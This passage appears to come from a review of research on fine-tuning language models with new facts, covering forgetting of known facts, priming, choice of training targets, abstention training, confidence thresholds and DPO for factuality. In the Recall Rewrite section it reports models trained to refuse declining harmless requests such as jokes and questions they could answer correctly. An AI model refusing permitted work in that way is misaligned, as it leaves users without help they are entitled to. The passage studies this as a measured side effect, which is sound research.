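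The simpler remedy is to train only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research links the storage of facts especially to feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues froze one type of layer and trained the other. The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered correctly at the end of training. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at about 93%.

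| Training method | New facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | not trained | 95.8 |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Limiting how far the weights moved reduced it much less. The associative memory suggests that this is because a limit on the weights treats every direction of change alike, whereas the damage shows up in the scores of competing answers. The researchers also tried applying the self-distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, and this worked about as well as the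 full penalty. When they used 76 random tokens instead, the model forgot as much as it did without any penalty.

How well self-distillation works depends on when the teacher copy is saved. A copy saved before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the worst held-out accuracy of those tested, perhaps because it had not learned the question format and held the model back from learning it. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85 to 86% without it.

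Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This might suit a developer who wants to change how a model answers, but the model would still put Benedict in the wrong place. How well the method works on larger models is also unclear. In an appendix on their 7- and 8-billion-weight models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention weights is not enough to protect old facts, and that training must be limited to a single attention matrix. Their figures for the smallest model contradict this.

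Training only on well-known facts can also disturb old ones. It preserved other HighlyKnown facts, but accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 4 or 5%. When the training data also included the unknown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts stayed near 14%. Perhaps practising easy recall makes the model less likely to produce answers it can only just retrieve.

Both remedies also worked in the Alpaca test. Held-out accuracy fell 2.6 points with standard SFT, but rose 3.1 points with self-distillation and 4.3 points with attention-only training. Another language model compared each model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. It chose the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT, 47.2% for attention-only training and 38.8% for the base model. These scores vary by a point or two between runs, so the gap between self-distillation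 and standard SFT is too small to show which is better. Small differences in factual accuracy are also unreliable, because that test had only 229 questions.

### Guessing and overlap together

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that overlap is a main cause and that guessing does not explain their results. Kang and colleagues could still be right about guessing, because they tested questions the model could never answer, while Kaplan's team tested answers it used to give and then lost. A model could learn to guess about unfamiliar villages and, separately, lose a fact about Milan because Bergadena's key is close to Milan's.

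The experiment with identifiers is also consistent with a more flexible version of the guessing explanation. "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like a place name, so the model could learn to make up countries for such strings and still answer normally about places with ordinary names. Training on plausible names like Bergadena would lead it to make up countries for similar names, including real ones. This version therefore also predicts that more plausible names do more damage.

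The wrong answers might help distinguish the two explanations. If the model now places Milan in the same country as the most similar invented towns, the cause is probably overlap between individual facts. If its wrong answers for all cities follow the overall mix of countries in the training file, the model is more likely to be guessing.

### Damage to other kinds of question

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on some types of question makes a model worse at others. This is harder to explain by overlap between names, because a village and a company should have fairly different keys. Many small overlaps could add up in principle, but training on a million random identifiers did little harm to facts about real places, which suggests that they don't add up to much. The wording of the question may be a better explanation, because a model's vector for a name also depends on the words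 that come before it.

Dang and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they made one of their four types of biographical fact entirely unknown, accuracy also fell on a separate test of real facts from Wikidata, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. To see why, they examined the model's attention layers. As a model produces each token, these layers divide a fixed total among all earlier tokens, and tokens with larger shares contribute more to the result. They measured the share that went to the person's name just as the model began to state the fact about that person.

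The more unknown facts the training set contained, the smaller this share became and the more errors the model made about people it had known. Training on known facts increased the share. This makes sense if the model is learning to guess. An unfamiliar name doesn't help it predict the answer, so it can lower its loss by relying on the rest of the question. If it then pays less attention to all names, it will also do worse on people it knows, so learning to guess could damage old facts after all.

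The correlation alone doesn't show that attention is the cause, so the researchers also trained models with a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. These models made considerably fewer errors on the affected type of fact and on the Wikidata questions. However, a model trained only on known facts did slightly worse with the penalty.

Another experiment compared the effects of wording and meaning. One of the original tasks was to say whether a person's birth year was odd. Some variants kept most of the words but changed the meaning, such as whether the year was even. Others kept the meaning but changed the words, such as whether the year could "be classified under the category of odd values". The researchers trained the model on the original tasks with people it had not learned about, then tested it on the variants with people it had learned about.

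| Test question | Share of words in common | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts disrupted old ones far more when the two shared words than when they shared meaning. Corrections that all follow one template, such as "Where is X located?", may therefore make the model worse at answering similarly worded questions on other subjects. Varying the wording might limit this, but they did not test it.

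Their remedy, KnownPatch, is the late dose of known facts described earlier. With a 20% dose, the model's accuracy and its attention to names both recovered, and it did slightly better on the Wikidata questions than a model trained only on known facts.

The late examples did not include the test facts, so the model must have retained many of the answers it had stopped giving. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the forgetting in their experiments may be failed recall rather than erased knowledge.

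### New answers in the wrong places

Learning a fact can also make its answer appear in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

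After training on the text about joy, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word for sand and human skin. To measure this, Sun and colleagues divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged the result over many unrelated sentences:

priming = average of [p after(keyword) / p before(keyword)]

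The effect was strongest in sentences on the same theme, such as other sentences about colours. It was much weaker in sentences on other themes but did not disappear.

The probability that the model gave the keyword in the new text before training predicted the amount of priming. If that probability was below about one in a thousand, the trained model tended to give the keyword in other sentences too, but above that level it mostly didn't. The pattern was visible after three presentations of the text, spaced 20 batches apart. A developer could use this probability as a warning sign. Finding it for "Hubbard County" after the Benedict question takes one run of the model, whereas sorting the same question with SliCK takes 170 sampled answers.

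It isn't clear why the threshold exists. A single training step pushes the model toward the right answer with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. That strength is nearly the same whether p is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. A word that starts with a lower probability needs more steps to become likely, so priming might grow with the amount of learning. In PaLM 2, priming and learning rose together over the first five steps, but in Llama and Gemma they did not. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism "still eludes" them.

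One way to reduce priming is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising, for instance by describing a bright orange-red before naming vermilion. For the texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. It also worked better than paraphrasing the text or adding its logical consequences.

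The other method is to discard the largest 8% of the weight updates. Engineers who want a smaller update usually do the opposite and keep the largest changes. In PaLM 2, discarding them lowered priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation of the new text largely intact. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident while testing which updates mattered, and do not know why it works. They checked that the model still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, which is a much looser test than asking it for individual facts.

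## What should the model be taught to say about facts it does not know?

Training a model on facts it lacks can make it lose facts it had, so the true answer isn't always the best training target. For example, in Becker and colleagues' training data, the reference answer to a question about what dark matter is correctly gives its share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. But Qwen 3 4B, the small base model they fine-tuned, gave 27% in all ten of its answers about the figure, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy combined. A developer could train the model on any of four targets.

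| Target | What the training answer contains |
|---|---|
| The true answer | A description of dark matter, with the figure 85% |
| The answer with the claim removed | The same description, without a figure |
| The model's own answer | A description with the figure 27% |
| Abstention | "I don't know" |

Only the first could teach the model the right figure. The other three are meant instead to reduce false statements about everything else.

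### Better answers, worse model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning on accurate targets with fine-tuning on the model's own answers. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents in its prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each kind of biography, covering 500 people, and tested both copies by having them write biographies of a set of 183 people without documents. The last two columns of the table are averages per biography.

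| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The documents made the base model's biographies much more accurate, but the copy trained on those biographies was less accurate than the copy trained on biographies written from memory. The gap of 2.2 points is small for a test on 183 people and wouldn't prove much alone. The effect was far clearer when preference training used the document-backed biographies as the better answers and those from memory as the worse ones. The score then fell to 23.5.

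Lin and colleagues think this happened because the documents put facts the model hadn't learned into the training targets. The counts fit that explanation, since the copy trained on document-backed biographies made about two more false claims than the other copy and no more true ones. It had apparently learned to give as much detail as a writer with documents, even though it had none to draw on.

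Their full method, FLAME, keeps the human-written responses to training prompts that don't call for facts, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For factual prompts, it replaces the human response with ten answers sampled from the base model, prompted with five similar prompts and their human responses as examples. The researchers tried this on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers.

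The FActScore on biographies rose to 49.5, from 44.7 with training on human responses alone. Wrong claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9. On two other sets of factual prompts, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on one and stayed about the same on the other (54.4 and 54.2). The answers were about as helpful as before, according to a language model that compared them. When the researchers trained the model on its own answers for every prompt, including requests for stories, it became slightly less helpful.

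Neither fine-tuned model matched the base model, which scored 53.1 on biographies when its prompt included a few examples. The base model also made fewer claims, about 29 per biography compared with 48 for the model trained on human responses. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from longer answers, which include details on which the model is less reliable.

### Obscure facts do harm even when the model has seen them

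Facts in a target can cause problems even when they aren't new to the model. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, built an artificial language in which each fact consisted of a subject token, a relation token and an answer token. Some subjects appeared much more often than others in pretraining, but every fact was included, and the model could complete all of them in their original form. The researchers then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same facts in a new format.

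Fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy on held-out questions than fine-tuning on the rarest ones. The gap shrank after more pretraining, when even the rare facts had appeared many times.

The same thing happened with real questions and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Training on the half of the questions about better-known facts beat training on the other half by 7% on MMLU, 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. It also did as well as training on both halves, so adding the lesser-known facts did not improve accuracy, even though their answers were correct.

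To explain this, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a model with a single attention layer. They define the salience of a fact as the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer:

S = φ(answer)ᵀ W φ(subject)

Here φ is a token's vector and W is the matrix that stores the associations. When the model answers a question, it splits its attention between the subject and the words that show what kind of question it is. They prove that it can give a wrong answer when

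share of attention on the subject ≤ d / S

where d is a constant. Suppose d is 1, which is an invented value. A fact with a salience of 10 is safe until the subject's share drops to 10%, but a fact with a salience of 2 is already at risk at 50%. Fine-tuning on facts with low salience moves attention away from the subject, because the question type is then the more useful clue. The model learns to answer "actor" to questions about occupations, and obscure people suffer first. Fine-tuning on facts with high salience moves attention back.

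This result is for a one-layer model, but Dang and colleagues later measured the same shift of attention away from people's names in real models. So a developer who wants better answers about obscure villages may do better to train on corrections about well-known cities.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Gekhman's finding that MaybeKnown examples are better for training than HighlyKnown ones, because the better-known half of a dataset probably contains many of both.

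### Removing the claims a model cannot recall

If obscure facts in the targets do harm, a developer can remove them. This is easy with short questions but harder with long answers, where one unknown detail may sit among twenty known ones. Becker and colleagues designed a method for this, Recall Rewrite, and tested it on 3,467 prompts and responses from Open Assistant.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, first splits each response into separate claims, about 18 on average. Of the 64,301 claims, 38% need no stored knowledge, for example because they only repeat the prompt or express an opinion, and these always stay. For each of the others, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that should bring out the claim. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if both of these conditions hold:

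questions with at least one supporting answer ≥ 2

questions with at least one contradicting answer ≤ 2

The method requires two supporting questions in case one gives the answer away, and allows two contradicting ones because vague questions can have several right answers. Finally, GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Qwen 3 4B knew 79.4% of the claims that needed knowledge. The method removed the other 8,199 and turned 302 of the responses into refusals. One of those responses had correctly attributed a lyric to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model attributed the lyric to U2 all ten times. The whole process cost about $44.

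The test is far from perfect. It rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three answers named another city, even though nine of the ten gave the right year. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers, and the method removed them only because too few answers clearly supported them.

The researchers compared five ways of preparing the same data. Three were standard SFT, FLAME and Recall Rewrite. The fourth, UNIT-cut (Wu et al., 2025), removes claims to which the model gives a low probability. The fifth, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own answers, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The table shows the results on 500 biographies, with the numbers of unsupported claims calculated from the other columns.

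| Training targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed nearly four fifths of the unsupported claims and about half of the supported ones. UNIT-cut does less well on the supported-claim rate, but it removed a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. For many uses, that would be the better result.

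Most of the refusals were sensible. The standard model answered 248 of the 252 prompts that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one refusal concerned a person whom the standard model described mostly correctly, the Brazilian president Lula da Silva.

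The changes were smaller on WildHalu, a test on 500 real people and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. Eight of those refusals were about subjects that the standard model had described mostly correctly. For one of them, the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the standard model's claims were true.

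The Recall Rewrite model also refused more questions about things that don't exist, as it should. With invented concepts, it refused 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 43.9% for the standard model. But a smaller share of its refusals were justified (71.4%, compared with 79.0% for the standard model).

Some of the unnecessary refusals look easy to fix. The model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. In the training data, GPT-5 mini had wrongly replaced the responses to some creative prompts with refusals, including the response to "Tell me a funny joke!", and in seven cases it wrote a refusal although it had removed no claims. Apart from these refusals, the model's general abilities hardly changed.

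### Known claims or more refusals?

The comparison between methods doesn't show that unknown claims caused the errors, because the training sets also differ in other ways. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a second test with three training sets that varied in their share of known claims. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In the answers that needed knowledge, all of the claims were known in one set, half in another and none in the third. These are the results on biographies.

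| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model refused often only when every claim in the training answers was known, although it was trained on the same 302 refusals in all three cases. It may learn when to refuse from the contrast between answers about things it knows and refusals about things it doesn't, which would not be possible when the answers are also full of unknown claims. Kang and colleagues saw something similar when they assigned "I don't know" targets at random.

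The table also shows that the effect isn't gradual. When half the training claims were unknown, the model did about as badly as when all of them were. The standard model did worse than both, with 36.0%, even though about 79% of the claims in its training answers were known. This is presumably because its training answers were longer and didn't include the 302 refusals. So the share of known claims clearly matters, but other factors must matter too.

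In another experiment, they applied Recall Rewrite as before but kept only 100 refusals in the training set. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported-claim rate was 43.9% instead of 56.2%. This rate was slightly below that of UNIT-cut, which also produced many more supported claims. On biographies, at least, Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut seems to come mostly from teaching the model when to refuse, and less from removing claims within answers.

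### Why the model's own answers did not help here

FLAME improved factual accuracy when Lin and colleagues tested it, but not when Becker and colleagues did, although both used Open Assistant. One likely reason it didn't help in the second test is that FLAME trains a model on its own answers, including the wrong ones. In the dark matter example, it would teach the model to say 27%. Evidence Rewrite, which removes such errors, did better than FLAME, but it changes the data in other ways too, so removing errors may not be the only cause. Evidence Rewrite also produced fewer supported claims.

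Larger models make fewer errors of this kind. Lin and colleagues compared the model's own answers with human responses only on a 70-billion-weight model, while Becker and colleagues used a 4-billion-weight model, which had more errors to copy.

The number of samples may also matter. If the targets are drawn from the model's own probabilities, they match those probabilities on average, so over many samples the changes to each token's score cancel out and the model would learn nothing about facts, true or false. This holds only roughly for FLAME, because the base model has examples in its prompt when it writes the answers. Lin and colleagues used ten samples per factual prompt, which brings the average change closer to zero. Becker and colleagues describe a single sample, which they trained on for five passes. Any false detail in that sample would then be reinforced, with no other samples to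 offset it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by varying the number of samples.

If the argument is right, fine-tuning a model on its own answers can avoid the harm of training it on unfamiliar facts, but it can't correct the model's errors.

### Changing the loss and keeping the answers

It is also possible to leave the answers as they are and change how strongly the model learns from them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, mark the tokens in each training answer that state facts, and give each sentence a risk score according to how poorly supported its facts are. A sentence that relies on a risky earlier sentence takes over its risk. On risky factual tokens, they add a second term to the loss:

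loss = standard loss + λ × average of [α × −log(1 − p(target token))]

The weight α grows with the risk, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The standard loss raises the target's probability, while the penalty lowers it, most strongly when that probability is already high. The penalty applies only if the target is the model's first choice and would still be so after losing a share of its probability proportional to the risk. A claim with the maximum risk score therefore never receives the penalty, because it would lose all of its probability in this test.

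The average score on three factual tests rose modestly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the smallest model, two of the four values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried gave a lower average than standard SFT, so its gain may be noise. Two of the three tests gave the model retrieved passages to answer from, and the third checked answers against a reference text. The results therefore provide little evidence about closed-book questions.

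They also tested NOVA, a 2025 method that drops whole training examples that are unfamiliar to the model. It raised the factual average for both Qwen models but lowered it by about four points for Llama. Dropping examples is simpler than rewriting them, but the model loses whatever else it could have learned from them.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Removing a claim from the training data doesn't show the model what to do when it lacks a fact, so the training data also needs examples in which the correct response is to say "I don't know." R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for training models to express uncertainty about questions they couldn't answer.

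Gekhman and colleagues took their training set with equal numbers of Known and Unknown examples and replaced the answers to the Unknown ones with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model fine-tuned on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the true answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The replacement therefore raised accuracy on the questions the model answered, but lowered the total number of right answers to about 36% of the test questions. The table shows what happens to 100 test questions, calculated from the published figures.

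| Targets for Unknown examples | Passes | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| True answers | 50 | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With early stopping, the new targets removed about 35 wrong answers but also 7 right ones. They also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and it declined only slightly more questions. This is consistent with the harm coming from learning thousands of separate new facts, since "I don't know" is the same answer every time.

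Later methods have tried to make abstention more selective. SEAL, a 2025 method, adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. When a training target doesn't fit the model's knowledge, the model can put probability on that token instead of imitating the target. A further loss term discourages this when the model could get the target right. Xu and colleagues included SEAL in their tests but generated the answers more simply than the original method did. SEAL raised the factual average by about two points for Qwen 3 8B, lowered it by one for the 4B version and made no difference for Llama.

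All of these methods rely on a judgement about what the model knows, and that judgement can be wrong. Some facts labelled Unknown are in the weights, and models can recover some of these by reasoning before they answer. A model that has learned to decline such questions without reasoning first would miss the ones it could have recovered.

The judgement of what a model knows can also go out of date during training. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on MaybeKnown facts only and then sorted all the facts again. They found that 7,980 of the 25,986 WeaklyKnown facts and 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown facts had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, though none of them were in the training set. Another 7,144 of the 34,426 HighlyKnown facts had moved down. Some of this movement was chance, but a second test of the model without fine-tuning showed that much of it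 was not.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model inferred some of the facts from others it had learned. It may instead have become better at producing answers it had already stored. In a second round, they train on the facts that are MaybeKnown by then and mix in some HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting. They report that the model gained 24% more knowledge as a result. Labelling all the Unknown facts "I don't know" at the start would have trained the model to decline some questions it would soon have answered correctly.

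### How sure should a model be before it answers?

Whether 7 right answers are worth 35 wrong ones depends on what a wrong answer costs. A trivia app can afford more errors than a pharmacy. To put this into numbers, give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer −c points and "I don't know" 0 points. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

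Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which is the case when p > c / (1 + c). To make the model answer only when it is more than t sure, set c / (1 + c) = t and solve for c:

c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer has to be 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. Suppose a model gives Louisiana a 60% chance of being the right answer to the Benedict question. With a threshold of 50%, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a threshold of 75%, guessing earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so it should decline.

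Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a rule to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions. Their preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3. Other researchers write the rule differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies all the points by 1 − t, so that the average score for answering is simply p − t. Another version gives t points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the three look like this:

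| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| The same, scaled down | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

All three rank models in the same order, because you can convert each into the next by multiplying every score by a constant or adding a constant to it.

Applying the rule to the two models that Gekhman and colleagues trained shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The figures are points per 100 questions at early stopping.

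| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Trained on true answers | Trained on "I don't know" | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 43 | 36 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −14 | 14 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −128 | −31 | 0 |

The model trained to abstain does better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.2 points. But at a threshold of 75%, it would do better to abstain on every question, since only 61.8% of its answers are right. It learned to decline hopeless questions but still answers many doubtful ones, because only the Unknown training examples had "I don't know" as their target. Relabelling the WeaklyKnown examples as well would probably make it more cautious, but the developer would still have to choose one level of caution for all users.

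Reinforcement learning can apply the rule directly, because the software can award points after each answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier attempts. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, equivalent to a threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each of several penalties. Each model trained in these ways has one fixed threshold, whereas the paper's method, RLEC, trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. RLEC reportedly keeps most of the model's general abilities and matches confidence to accuracy about as well as other methods.

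Some evidence suggests that models can do part of this without special training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first had GPT-4o answer questions and measured its confidence by the adjusted probabilities of its answers. GPT-4o made fewer errors when its confidence was higher. When it was then allowed to abstain, the same measure was the best predictor of when it would do so. It abstained half the time at a confidence of 77%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 points for a wrong answer. The researchers had not told it to use that threshold, which may be quite wrong for a particular use.

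A scoring rule gives a model a reason to decline, but the model still has to estimate how likely it is to be right. It can fail because that estimate is wrong, or because it doesn't follow the rule's threshold even when the estimate is accurate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a test that separates these two failures. The researchers give the model a candidate answer, the probability that it is correct and the scoring rule, then ask whether it will give the answer or abstain. The model only has to compare two numbers, so if it still answers below the threshold, more accurate estimates won't fix the problem.

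## Does rewarding true answers work better than copying them?

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) record for Toledo District trains a model to copy "Punta Gorda" and leaves out "Belmopan", the wrong answer the model tends to give. Preference training uses both answers, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. In most experiments, these two methods lower the error rate more than copying does. However, the experiments rarely compare the methods under the same conditions, and part of the gain often comes from models writing less or refusing more questions.

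### What the wrong answer adds

The usual form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a question, a better answer, a worse answer and a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × ( log [p(better) / p_ref(better)] − log [p(worse) / p_ref(worse)] ) )

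Here p is the current model's probability for an answer and p_ref is the reference model's. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the gap between them into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the gap widens. With a large β, a small gap is enough to bring the loss close to zero, which keeps the model near the reference.

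In an invented example, a model gives Belmopan a probability of 0.6, Punta Gorda 0.3 and Dangriga, another town in Belize, 0.1. At first the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the first step raises Punta Gorda's score by 0.5 and lowers Belmopan's by 0.5. The gap between the two logarithms is then 1, and the loss is 0.31. The table compares this with one step of SFT on the right answer.

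| Answer | Before | After one SFT step | After one DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmopan (the worse answer) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Punta Gorda (the better answer) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Dangriga (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both methods work here, but DPO works much less well on the Benedict question. The model initially gives Louisiana a probability of 0.60, New Mexico 0.39 and Hubbard County, the right answer, 0.01. Three SFT steps raise Hubbard County to 0.40. Three DPO steps on the pair "Hubbard County" and "Louisiana" raise it to 0.04, while New Mexico rises to 0.60. Training on the pair lowers Louisiana's probability, but most of that probability goes to New Mexico, whose score DPO leaves unchanged. Preference pairs therefore work better when the model already gives the right answer a substantial probability.

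The loss also depends only on how probable the better answer is relative to the worse one, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster.

Training on pairs of original and corrected answers has an advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the answers are long. If a corrected biography differs from the original in one date, the words before that date have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel out of the loss. Training then concentrates on the date and what follows it, whereas SFT trains the model on every word of the biography.

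### Pairs drawn from the model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built pairs of better and worse answers without human fact-checkers. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, it also wrote six answers to each of six questions. GPT-3.5 then split every answer into claims. One version of the method scored each claim by checking it against Wikipedia. The other turned the claim into a question, had Llama answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as a confidence score. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the one whose claims had the higher average score was labeled better, so ten biographies gave up to 45 pairs.

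They then ran DPO and asked the models about people and conditions that were not in the training set. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer for models based on Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the sampled answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
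| DPO, pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The share of false claims was 10.5% on biographies, compared with 25.2% for Llama 2 Chat, and 21.7% on medical questions, compared with 36.4%. These shares match the headline reductions of 58% and 40%. Training on other people's biographies can't have taught the model the test subjects' birthplaces, so it must have become better at choosing which of its stored facts to state. The version based on the models' own confidence is especially interesting because it used no outside source to judge which claims were true.

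Human raters confirmed the improvement. They checked the Llama 1 versions and rated 84.6% of the claims in biographies as accurate after DPO, up from 58.2% after SFT alone. On medical questions, they found a gain of about 18 points, compared with 27 in the automatic check.

This doesn't settle whether rewarding true answers works better than copying them, because the SFT model was trained to copy all the sampled answers, including the false ones. The improvement may also be narrow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* covers two kinds of prompt and tests each on more prompts of the same kind. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that nearly all the preference methods tested made Llama 3 8B more accurate on biographies, the type of text in the training pairs, but nearly all did poorly on other material, such as questions with false premises.

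### Pairs made from corrections

A developer with a file of corrections would more naturally pair the model's false answer with its corrected version. For closed-book questions, this can make the model less factual, as it did when Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of documents as the better answers. They concluded that training on a model's own output seems crucial for both SFT and DPO.

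The same kind of pair also works when the prompt contains the facts. *RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Qwen model to answer from documents in its prompt, and defined a hallucination as a statement that the documents contradict or don't support. Its method, Hallucination Aware Tuning, uses a detection model to find such statements and describe what is wrong with them. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrites the answer, and the detection model checks the result. The original and the rewrite form a DPO pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. The method also corrects mild exaggerations, such as an answer that called a restaurant's Honey Avocado Ale "popular among customers" when only one reviewer had recommended it.

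Models trained on these pairs tended to write less, since removing a sentence is the easiest way to remove an error. To discourage this, the researchers deleted a random sentence from some of the good answers and used the shortened versions as worse answers. Pairs made this way accounted for 4,551 of the 19,721.

Human annotators found hallucinations in 34.4% of the answers before training and 25.7% after it. The detection model measured a larger drop, from 36.9% to 22.7%, but it was also used to help produce the training data. The annotators judged the trained model's answer better 40.8% of the time and the original's better 33.2% of the time. The main comparisons were with the original model and with regenerating faulty answers, so they don't show whether SFT on the rewritten answers would have done as well.

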